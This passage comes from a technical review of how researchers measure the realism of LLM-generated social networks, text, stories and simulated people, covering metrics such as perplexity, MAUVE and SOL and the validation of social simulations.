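Density, clustering and the other structural measures depend only on who is connected to whom. If we kept every friendship in one of these networks but reassigned the party labels at random, the structural scores would stay the same, while the ratio of cross-party ties would rise from 0.34 to about 1. A structural comparison therefore can't detect political sorting unless the sorting is so extreme that it breaks the network apart, as it did with GPT-4o. The eight real networks had no information on party, so Chang and colleagues took their political comparisons from other studies.

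This matters most when researchers run simulations on such networks. Someone studying how opinions spread could start from a structurally realistic network and find severe polarisation caused only by the exaggerated sorting.

Later experiments found similar problems. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) generated 192 networks with three versions of GPT-4.1, using prompts in four languages and set in four countries. In three of their four prompting methods, political party was usually the strongest influence on friendship, and people sorted by party more than has been reported for real online networks. When the model wrote the whole network at once, age usually mattered most. Prompts in Hindi sharply changed how much the same 50 people sorted by religion. Each condition had only two random seeds, so the broad pattern is more reliable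 than any single comparison.

Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, based 100 characters on individual respondents to a US election survey. The respondents had rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans. Five language models then chose friends for each character, and the researchers checked whether those friends matched the partisan mix the respondent had reported.

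Of 1,000 generated networks, 332 fell within the range of 57 real networks on all five structural measures. The networks with the most realistic structure weren't the most politically accurate. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest share of plausible networks, 61%, but it gave people, including Republicans, too few Republican friends. Only 2% of the networks were plausible when the model considered one possible friend at a time, but for several models this method came closer to the survey than other methods did. The two Llama models separated the parties too strongly, and the larger one had errors of more than one point on the five-point scale.

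Even the overall level of political sorting can hide errors about individuals. Tonin and colleagues compared networks that had almost equal sorting and came from the same model, and found that the same character could be surrounded by people with quite different politics in each. Some of the mismatch with the survey may come from the comparison itself, since respondents reported on friends and family together, while the models chose friends from a list of strangers. That can't explain why the models erred in different directions, because all of them were compared with the same survey.

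### Contact networks for epidemics

Epidemiologists use another kind of generated network to simulate how a disease spreads. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Complexity and Realism of Synthetic Social Contact Networks*, Karra, Swarup and Graham (2018) examined one for Montgomery County, Virginia. Its builders combined census data, travel surveys and maps to give each of 63,129 artificial residents a home and a weekly schedule. Two residents are in contact if they are in the same place at the same time.

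This rule gives each resident an average of 1,443 contacts, which is far too many because people don't meet everyone in the same shopping centre. Karra and colleagues therefore kept all contacts at home but only a small random share of the others. They described each resulting network by 34 measures of its structure and used a program to sort these networks, five real networks and twelve from simple mathematical models into six groups. The program put the four networks that combined several activities in the same group as the real ones and in a different group from the mathematical models. The network of home contacts alone was an outlier because it consists mostly of separate households.

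The real networks are a weak standard for this purpose because none of them recorded physical contact. They included an email network, a file-sharing network and two economic datasets. The grouping also did not reflect a difference that matters a great deal in an epidemic. Two of the four combined networks differed only in the share of school contacts they kept. The one that kept 1% averaged 36 contacts per person, and the one that kept 10% averaged 81. A disease would normally spread much faster in the second network, yet both were grouped with the real ones.

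Karra and colleagues suggest that future work measure each person's chance of becoming infected. Earlier researchers had simulated epidemics on networks built by different methods and found significant differences between them. Such a simulation is a more relevant test for an epidemiologist than the 34 structural numbers, provided it can be compared with a record of a real outbreak.

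## Measuring the realism of generated text

Many automatic scores for text rely on the probabilities a language model assigns to words, because a model can assign them to any text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The best known is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise per word in bits. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words.

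### Why probable text can read as unnatural

Suppose a message repeats the sentence "The bus is late." ten times. The words of the first copy might average 4 bits of surprise, which gives a perplexity of 16. The model then predicts the repetition, so the average might fall to 2 bits for the second copy, 1 bit for the third and 0.15 bits for each later one (a probability of 90% per word). All ten copies together average 0.8 bits, a perplexity of about 1.7. The message is far more predictable to the model than normal text, although no one would write it.

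In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, GPT-2 gave a repeated phrase a higher probability with each repetition. A program that looks for the most probable text therefore gets stuck in loops. The study also compared human text with 5,000 passages generated by each of several methods for choosing the next word.

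| Method of choosing words | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | Zipf coefficient | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Always the likeliest word | 1.50 | 73.66% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Beam search, which keeps the 16 most probable partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Random choice among the 40 likeliest words | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Random choice among all words | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.93 | 0.28 |
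| Random choice among the likeliest words that together have 95% probability (nucleus sampling) | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Human text lies between the extremes, as Theis's argument about typical items would predict. Holtzman and colleagues suggest a reason specific to language: people avoid stating the obvious, so they rarely write several highly predictable words in a row. They conclude that the perplexity of generated text should be close to that of human text, not as low as possible.

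Text can match human perplexity and still be gibberish. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) showed this in *MAUVE* by building a generator that filled the first 15% of each text with random words, then picked the rest to keep the running perplexity near the human level. The resulting gibberish differed from human text by 0.05 in perplexity, compared with 1.54 for nucleus sampling.

Perplexity also depends on which model calculates it. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, used GPT-2 Large to score texts by four sizes of GPT-2. GPT-2 Large gave its own texts a perplexity of 7.5 and those of the larger, more capable GPT-2 XL a worse 8.5. Perplexity also improved as the researchers replaced more of a sample with copies of a single text. It is an average over separate texts, so a lack of variety between them does not affect it.

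Developers of language models more often use perplexity to measure how probable human text is under their own model. This doesn't involve any generated text, so it can't show what happens when the model writes. It also doesn't work for methods such as nucleus sampling, which give many words a probability of zero, because a single such word in the human text makes the perplexity infinite.

### Word frequencies, repetition and self-similarity

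Other statistics describe the text directly. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one. The Zipf coefficient measures how steeply frequency falls with rank, and a value of 1 fits the law exactly. It does not measure word order. In the table above, beam search has a coefficient of 0.94, almost the same as the human 0.93, although 29% of its passages ended in a loop.

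Self-BLEU measures how much a generator's texts vary. BLEU counts how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts, and Self-BLEU uses the generator's other texts as the references. Lower scores mean more variety, but the target is again the human score of 0.31, because sampling from the full vocabulary scores lower, at 0.28, yet produces incoherent text.

Repetition also occurs without obvious loops. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that a language model's prediction for the next word had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people actually wrote. Models that favour probable words also overuse common words and underuse rare ones.

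*Evaluating Text Humanlikeness via Self-Similarity Exponent* (Pershin, 2025) applies a measure from the study of fractals, which are patterns that look alike at different scales. Human texts had a self-similarity exponent of 0.57. Qwen models not trained to follow instructions had higher exponents, and those with such training came closer to the human value. Generated text could match the human exponent and still be unrealistic in other ways.

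### MAUVE

MAUVE, the metric that Kang and colleagues used on conversations, compares whole collections of texts. Pillutla and colleagues, who developed it, wanted a single score to reflect two errors, a lack of fidelity and a lack of diversity. The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect a set of human texts and a set of generated texts, typically about 5,000 of each.
2. Turn each text into an embedding with a language model. Pillutla and colleagues used GPT-2 Large.
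3. Pool the embeddings and sort them into clusters of similar texts, 500 by default.
4. Count the share of human texts and the share of generated texts in each cluster, which gives two histograms.
5. Mix the two histograms in every proportion, measure how far each one is from each mixture, and plot the results as a curve. The score is the area under the curve.

An example with three clusters shows how the last step works. Suppose that half of the human texts are news reports, a quarter are recipes and a quarter are personal stories, although real clusters have no such labels. The generator writes half news reports and half recipes, but no stories.

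The distance from a histogram P to a mixture R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(j) × ln(P(j)/R(j)) over the clusters j. The divergence from the human histogram directly to the generated one would be infinite because the generator never writes stories, so the mixture includes some human texts. MAUVE then converts each divergence into a closeness of exp(−5 × divergence), which is 1 for identical histograms.

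| Human share of the mixture | News, recipes and stories in the mixture | Closeness of generated texts to the mixture | Closeness of human texts to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 50%, 44%, 6% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 50%, 31%, 19% | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.18 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, for example, the generated texts differ from the mixture by 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.375) = 0.144, which gives a closeness of exp(−5 × 0.144) = 0.49. With the generated texts' closeness on the horizontal axis and the human texts' on the vertical axis, the area under the curve is about 0.62. It would be 1 if the two histograms were identical.

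If we swap the two histograms, so that the generator writes stories and people never do, the score is again 0.62. The full curve shows which of the two errors is larger, but the score doesn't. The score also doesn't measure differences within a cluster. A generator that wrote the three kinds of text in the right proportions would score 1 even if all its recipes had some fault, as long as they stayed in the recipe cluster.

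### How well MAUVE agrees with people

Pillutla and colleagues asked 214 online workers to compare how eight generators continued web texts. The generators were four sizes of GPT-2, each with two ways of choosing words. For each pair of texts, the workers picked the more natural, more interesting or more sensible one. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the workers' ranking of the generators.

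| Metric | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| Difference in perplexity from human text | 0.810 | 0.643 | 0.738 |
| Zipf coefficient | 0.833 | 0.524 | 0.690 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.524 |

With eight generators, a correlation of 0.952 means that MAUVE's ranking differed from the workers' by only two swaps of adjacent generators. This is impressive, but all eight were versions of one 2019 model, and some wrote noticeably worse than others. MAUVE also correctly gave lower scores to longer texts, since GPT-2 tends to wander off its subject, whereas the Fréchet distance improved as the texts got longer.

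Later results are less consistent. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) compares two methods of choosing words, Contrastive Search and DoubleExp, on news, encyclopedia articles and books. DoubleExp had the better MAUVE score on all three, but human raters consistently rejected its texts.

### What the clusters capture

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, investigated why MAUVE works. In theory, MAUVE estimates a divergence between two distributions over all possible texts, and clustering only makes the estimate practical to compute. But the probabilities implied by the clusters correlated negatively with the generators' true probabilities for the same texts, so clustering gives a poor estimate of that divergence.

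Each of five divergences agreed better with human ratings when calculated from the clusters than from simple models of word sequences. Two older divergences, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, did slightly better than MAUVE's area under the curve. The clusters therefore explain MAUVE's success, and the curve of mixtures adds little.

To find out what the clusters respond to, Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human articles with 2,500 others that they had altered. Shuffling the words or removing common function words such as "that" and "so" made the articles look completely different from the originals. Swapping the first halves of articles, so that each one changed subject in the middle, also worsened the score. But removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, less than cutting the articles to a third of their length. Articles without these words scored better than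 unaltered text by GPT-2 XL, although any reader would notice the fault in the first sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues suggest that it may be useful for a metric to ignore basic grammatical mistakes, because good models rarely make them and the metric can then mainly measure coherence. However, a developer could raise the score on such a metric with text that nobody would accept as normal writing.

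A difference in length alone can produce a very low MAUVE score. *GEMCo* (2026), which tests stand-in data for confidential counselling conversations, split real data at the median message length and got a MAUVE of 0.060 between the short and long halves. A low score for a generator may therefore mean only that its replies are too long. The score also rises with the number of texts, so published scores are comparable only if their samples were the same size.

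*ACTG-ARL* (2025) notes that common embedding models read only the first 75 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. Weaker embedding models also gave the same synthetic texts higher scores than a stronger one. Pillutla and colleagues, however, found that rankings hardly changed when they varied the number of clusters or the embedding model. Together, these findings support using MAUVE to rank generators within one experiment, but not treating a score of 0.9 as a fixed level of realism.

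Kornhardt and colleagues found that MAUVE also failed to detect when words at the start of texts were replaced with random ones. The usual embedding is the language model's internal state after the last word, which depends little on how the text began. Their alternative, SOL, represents each text by the model's states at every word, so a text becomes a cloud of points and a collection becomes a set of clouds. It then calculates how far the clouds of one collection would have to move to match those of the other. An exact calculation would be too slow, so SOL projects the points onto many random lines, where finding the best match only requires sorting numbers. SOL detected the random openings and the repeated copies of one text, and its rankings agreed with human rankings more closely than MAUVE's did. It still can't detect differences that its language model doesn't represent.

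### The computational Turing test

A distance between collections doesn't show what gives a generator away. Pagan and colleagues designed what they call a computational Turing test to answer that question as well. It has three parts:

- **Detectability.** They train a classifier based on BERT, a language model made for analysing text, on equal numbers of human and generated messages.
- **Closeness of meaning.** They embed each generated reply and the reply that the real user wrote to the same post, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.
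- **Interpretable differences.** A second classifier uses only features that people can understand, such as word length, emojis, hashtags and a toxicity score. A word-counting tool called Empath also compares how often the two groups touch on 194 topics and emotions.

Pagan and colleagues applied the test to 20 replies each from 250 users of X, 492 users of a political forum on Reddit and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. The nine models came from the Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

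The large Llama was no more human-like than the small ones. Models that had only learned to continue text were harder to detect than versions trained to follow instructions. This seems to conflict with Pershin's result that instruction training brings the self-similarity exponent closer to the human value. The studies used different texts and models, but a model can also move closer to human text on one statistic while becoming easier to recognise by other statistics.

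Hashtags and emojis distinguished the models' text from human text on X, while word count and word length did so on Bluesky. The toxicity score was among the most useful features on every platform. The models also differed from people in how often they expressed affection, optimism and other emotions.

#### Why personas and fine-tuning did not reliably help

The researchers then added information to the models' instructions one step at a time and trained a new classifier after each step.

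| Step | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add a description of the user's interests and style, written by GPT-4o | Little change, sometimes a small increase |
| Add ten of the user's own replies as examples | Down by about 2 to 6 points |
| Add related earlier posts by the user | Down by a further 2 to 10 points |
| Train the model further on the platform's messages (fine-tuning) | Mixed, with large increases for some models |

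A description such as "sarcastic and interested in economic policy" doesn't specify what the user's sarcasm looks like, so the model may produce a different kind. Ten real replies show the user's spelling, length and tone directly. Pagan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that the models can adapt to a user but lack the specific cues to do so. Fine-tuning mostly helped the instruction-trained models, perhaps because they had more artificial habits to lose, and often made the others easier to detect.

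Improving one feature also exposed others. After the best combination of steps, hashtags and emojis no longer distinguished generated text from human text on X, and average word length became the strongest clue on all three platforms. Differences in topic and emotion shrank, most on X, but some differences in positive or negative emotion remained.

#### Sounding human and matching the human reply

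In a final step, each model wrote 20 replies to every post. The researchers then selected either the reply that a classifier was most likely to mistake for human writing or the one closest in meaning to the real user's reply. The table gives the median similarity to the real reply.

| Platform | Persona description only | Selected to look human | Selected for closeness of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
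| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Selecting replies to look human usually lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but also reduced their similarity to the human replies somewhat. Selecting for meaning raised the similarity a lot but often did little to make the replies harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what the human said are competing goals.

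The reported figures suggest a weaker conclusion. The two methods picked the same reply out of 20 in 5% to 10% of cases, and two unrelated methods would agree in 5%. If the goals conflicted, the methods would agree less often than chance. Among these replies, being hard to detect and resembling the real replies look almost independent, so a developer who generated many more candidates might well find some that do both. The earlier steps give better evidence of a conflict, because the prompts that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar to the real ones. On Reddit, for example, similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

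Similarity to one real reply is also a strict standard. Two people seldom give the same answer to a post, and one person would seldom give the same answer on different days, so a perfect imitation of a user would score well below 1. Selecting for meaning requires the real reply in advance, which a developer simulating new conversations doesn't have. Closeness of meaning matters when simulating how a particular person would respond, but detectability and the spread of topics and emotions are more relevant when simulating a crowd of plausible commenters.

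### What classifiers miss and readers notice

Although classifiers find patterns across thousands of messages that readers miss, readers also notice signs of their own. The experts in Wang and colleagues' study said they recognized machine text mostly by its content. Human writers mentioned concrete numbers, the names of people and institutions, exact places and dates, and web links, while the models wrote in generalities with little supporting detail. In Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh and Chinese, the experts also found that machine text lacked the cultural and religious nuances that native writers include.

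A summary score can easily miss such gaps. A news report that quotes "a local official" and one that names the mayor are about the same events in the same style, so MAUVE would probably put them in the same cluster. A trained classifier could learn the difference, but the developer couldn't tell from its accuracy alone that the missing names were the problem. When Wang and colleagues rewrote their prompts based on such observations, the gaps closed fully or partly in over half of the cases. A reader's complaint is therefore often more useful than a score for improving a generator, even if the reader is less accurate than the classifier.

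### Automatic scores for stories

Stories are a harder test, because readers judge them by qualities such as surprise and a personal voice. Developers use the same automatic scores and model judges in place of readers to measure both these qualities and realism, though they aren't the same. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five recent language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had 115 people rate the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them.

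Seven automatic metrics correlated weakly with people's ratings of the stories, mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text does not appear word for word on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with ratings of creativity. Perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with almost every quality, so readers tended to rate more predictable stories slightly higher. The highest correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and how elaborate people found a story.

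The researchers also had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rate the stories on the same qualities. The table shows three of the eleven.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Llama rated the machine-written stories higher on all eleven qualities, while people saw a significant difference on only two, authenticity and elaboration. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama hadn't written any of the stories, so it seems to favour the style of language models in general. It also gave every AI story full marks for creativity and five other qualities, so those scores can't be used to tell which was best. On the human stories, its ratings of surprise had a correlation of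 only 0.01 with people's.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the human ratings. Each story had only about two raters, so its average depends heavily on who they were, and no metric could predict it accurately. Also, 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Participants who read those translations were judging human plots in a machine's wording, which may have hidden differences between the human and AI stories. Neither problem explains why Llama favored the AI stories so consistently.

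Other model judges do better. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared three of them with three human annotators on 200 stories. The average correlation with the annotators' median rating was 0.44 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.25 and 0.30 for two smaller models that specialise in evaluation. One annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two, so Gemini agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

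*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that model judges rank story-writing systems much as people do but are poor at rating individual stories. In one experiment it describes, ratings by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 were almost unrelated to those of literary experts. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). A model judge may therefore be good enough to compare two generators over many stories. But when one of the writers is human, the preference that Tutone and colleagues found could decide the result.

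### Which readers to ask

Studies of stories also reach different results because their readers judge them differently. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) combined five collections containing 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 readers. The table shows how often readers in four of these collections preferred the AI's stories.

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | Preference for AI |
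|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small model trained on the task | 57.59% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 22.95% |
| 6 critics | Patricio Pron, an established novelist | GPT-4 | 13.12% |
| 7 critics and writers | Authors in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.16% |

To find out what the readers valued, Marco and colleagues described every story by 17 features, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood. They trained a separate classifier for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, then looked at which features most influenced its predictions. The readers fell into two groups, although the program had no information about who was an expert. One group, mostly lay readers, responded to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, mostly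 experts, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and shifts of feeling.

The table overstates how much of the difference comes from the readers. The critics compared AI stories with work by accomplished authors, while the business students compared them with work by average writers, so the critics may have preferred the human stories partly because the ones they read were better. The two groups of readers may also reflect differences in the stories, since everyone in a group of critics had read the same few kinds. Separating the two explanations would require lay readers and experts to judge the same texts.

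Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared how expert and lay readers judged imitations of well-known authors. The two groups disagreed until the models had been trained on each author's complete works. Judgments therefore depend on the audience, but experts' low opinion of earlier AI stories may not carry over to newer models. An automatic score that matched one group of readers on one generation of models needs to be checked again before developers use it for another audience or a newer model.

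## Measuring simulated people, drivers and game players

Unlike a finished story, a simulated person keeps acting, and each action depends on earlier ones and on how others responded. Companies train assistants on simulated customers, social scientists study how opinions spread among simulated citizens, and developers of self-driving cars test new software in simulated traffic. They all need to know whether the simulated behaviour resembles real behaviour over time.

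### What behaviour adds

A realistic simulated driver has to respond sensibly to situations that nobody recorded. Replaying recorded traffic around driving software is the simplest way to test it, but Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that the replayed cars don't react to what the software does. If the software brakes earlier than the original car did in the recording, the replayed car behind may drive into it. This makes replayed drivers seem much more aggressive than real ones. Drivers programmed with simple rules for following the car ahead, by contrast, give way too readily.

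Small errors also accumulate, because a simulator produces behaviour in short steps and each step starts from the result of the last. If a simulated driver has a 1% chance of making an unnatural movement in each tenth of a second, 55% of eight-second drives will contain at least one. The movement can also put the car in a position that never occurs in the recordings, so the simulator has no examples of how to recover. An open-loop test hides these problems because it gives the simulator the true history before every step, whereas in a closed-loop test the simulator continues from its own output.

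Finally, the recording shows only one of the possible outcomes, while researchers want to compare the simulator with all of them. A driver who turned left at a junction might have turned right on another day, so a simulated driver who turns right isn't necessarily wrong.

### Four levels of behavioural realism

People who call simulated behaviour realistic can mean that each action is believable, that the average is right, that the spread is right, or that the simulation acts as one particular person would. To see how much these meanings can differ, suppose 100 people rate their trust in the local council from 1 (none) to 5 (complete), and two simulators each produce an answer for every person.

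| | Real people | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Answered 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Answered 3 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Answered 4 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Answered 5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Average answer | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Simulated answers that match the same person's real answer | – | about 20 | about 20 |

Every answer from Simulator A is believable, and the average is exactly right. But none of its simulated people distrust the council completely, while a fifth of the real people do. A council could use A to find its average rating, but a researcher studying polarisation would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

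Simulator B's answers have the right spread, but they don't depend on who is answering, so they match a person's real answer no more often than a random guess would. B can still be used to estimate how many people distrust the council, but it is useless for predicting how one resident would respond to a letter.

A simulator that matched every person would also match the distribution across the population, and one that matches the distribution also matches the average. Believability is separate from the other levels. A simulated population in which every family has 1.7 children could match the real average, though no such family exists.

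Simulator A lacks behavioural diversity, which *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists among the concerns about using language models in social simulations.

### Scoring against one recorded answer

Most developers check a simulated person by accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the real person's. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, argue that accuracy suits mathematics and programming, which have correct answers, but not human behaviour. The same person may choose a different dish from the same menu on different days, or answer a survey question differently when asked again, so the recorded answer is one draw from a distribution.

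In one of their examples, a graduate student says what matters most in choosing a job. The table adds invented probabilities. The real student's row shows how often the student would give each answer if we could ask many times under the same conditions.

| | Salary | Stability | Personal interest | Work-life balance | Distance from the real student | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
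| Real student | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Perfect model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 40% |
| Model that always answers "salary" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 40% |
| Nearly perfect model | 34% | 36% | 20% | 10% | 0.06 | 30% |

The distance is total variation. Accuracy can't distinguish the perfect model from the one that always answers "salary", because "salary" is the most probable answer for both. It also ranks the nearly perfect model last, because a small error makes "stability" that model's most probable answer.

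Wang, Chen and Wen also describe a more extreme case, in which a bad model scores higher on accuracy than a perfect one. If the student happened to answer "stability" on the day of the survey, a model that always predicts "stability" would get full marks and the perfect model would get none. This matters less when there are many questions, because on average no model can be more accurate than one that predicts each person's most likely answer, as the perfect model does. But adding questions does not remove the ties or the penalty for nearly perfect models.

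The problem grows with what Wang, Chen and Wen call subjectivity, the entropy of the person's answers divided by the largest entropy possible for that number of options. It is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and 1 for someone equally likely to give any of them. The student's value is 0.92. Wang, Chen and Wen prove that the error of any model that commits to a single answer must grow as subjectivity rises. Training a model to reproduce single recorded answers pushes it towards committing in this way.

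The SubjSim test measures the full distribution of answers each person might give. In it, 193 people answered 100 subjective questions by dividing balls among the possible answers to show how likely they were to give each one. The language model Qwen3-8B was then trained on only one answer per person and question. A new training method replaces each recorded answer with the mix of answers that similar people gave to the same question. Compared with the usual training method, it reduced the total variation distance from people's distributions by 31.2% and the Jensen–Shannon divergence by 45.9%.

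The balls show how people think they would answer, which may differ from how they would actually answer on several occasions. Asking some participants the same questions again a few weeks later would help check this. If the student's two answers were independent, they would agree only 30% of the time. A perfect simulator that drew one answer at random from the student's distribution would also match the student's recorded answer 30% of the time, so a 30% match rate could be an excellent result.

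### Simulated users in conversation

A conversation has unlimited possible responses, so researchers can't list the options and compare probabilities. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (*Real or Robotic?*, 2026) instead compared whole conversations. They took real conversations between people and chatbots from the WildChat collection and had language models play the person's part, producing 100,000 pairs of real and simulated conversations. They then measured how closely the two conversations in each pair agreed on textual properties, including style and the way the conversation developed.

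Agreement was relatively low, and the simulated users differed systematically from the real ones. The models did about equally well in English, Chinese and Russian, so a lack of training text in one language probably doesn't explain the differences.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, as it is with single social media replies. A systematic difference is stronger evidence, because random variation between people would cancel out over so many pairs. Ivey and colleagues also found that the models were better at simulating people who write like the model itself, so the models imitated only a narrow range of the users in the collection.

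An average over all users can hide this. Suppose a model imitates careful writers well but poorly imitates those who type only "doesnt work". Its average would look good on a collection of mostly careful writers. An assistant tested on these simulated users would rarely have to find out what "doesnt work" refers to, which is often the difficult part of a support conversation. Developers can check for this by reporting results separately for different kinds of user, such as those who write briefly and those who write at length.

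A simulated user's faults also affect the results of whatever the developer is testing. In the *MIMESIS* tests, the same agent succeeded far more often with users played by commercial models than with real people. A developer who needs an accurate success rate should therefore compare the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, as well as the text.

### Validating simulated societies

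Social scientists have used agent-based models since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling modelled how segregated neighbourhoods form. Each simulated person, or agent, follows simple rules, and the researcher studies the pattern they produce together. Language models let researchers build agents that talk, remember and plan instead of following such rules.

The best-known early example is Park and colleagues' 2023 generative agents, which lived in a small artificial town. According to Larooij and Törnberg's *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Park's team interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans and their reactions to events, and paid online workers to rate how believable the answers were. Park and colleagues also argued that news spread and relationships formed in the town as one would expect.

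These ratings measure only whether single answers are believable. An agent who says she will skip lunch to finish a painting sounds like a real person, even if few real painters would. The ratings were a reasonable standard for characters in a game-like world, but they don't show that the town could predict anything about a real one.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents represent people and interact. The table shows how the researchers in those studies checked their simulations. Some used more than one main check.

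| Check | Studies using it as a main check | Studies using it as supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Judgement by experts, online workers or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Comparison with data from real people | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with earlier simulations, argued in words | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison with earlier simulations, using measurements | 1 | 2 |
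| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

The published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), counts 15 studies that relied only on subjective checks and 22 that used them as their primary method. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which the review considers progress because older agent-based models often lacked such comparisons.

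Matching a well-known pattern can be weak evidence that a simulation is realistic. One study checked for the friendship paradox, which is that, on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. This is a mathematical property of nearly every network in which some people have more friends than others, so a generator that connected people at random would pass the same test. For example, in a group where one person has three friends who aren't friends with each other, the average person has 1.5 friends, while people's friends have 2.5 on average.

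Larooij and Törnberg also warn that language models have been trained on the research that first described these patterns, so a model may reproduce a published result even if the agents' interactions would not have produced it. A simulation that reproduces a pattern may still get its strength wrong. In one simulation of Reddit, agents tended to follow earlier likes and dislikes, as people do, but more strongly.

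Even a careful comparison with real data can measure the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg use the term operational validity, which requires a simulation to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. Researchers often simulate social media to find out how a change in the ranking of posts would affect users, but then check whether the generated posts read like real ones. Unless the ranking depends on writing style, this check gives little evidence that the simulation predicts the effect of the change. It would be more relevant to check whether the agents reply to the same kinds of posts as real users, and equally quickly.

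#### Validation work in 2026

The number of simulations is growing quickly. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for 2026. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises the common practice of presenting a few selected transcripts as proof of realism, with little information on how much results vary between runs. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) argues that researchers should put less effort into new simulations and more into shared benchmarks and open data.

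In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much results depend on details that researchers usually consider unimportant. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

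Ye and colleagues instructed agents with a description of a strategic player who wants to earn as much as possible. They wrote the description as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, keeping the meaning the same. With GPT-5.2, changing only the format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, over 30 runs per version. With another model, it shifted the rate by only 1 point.

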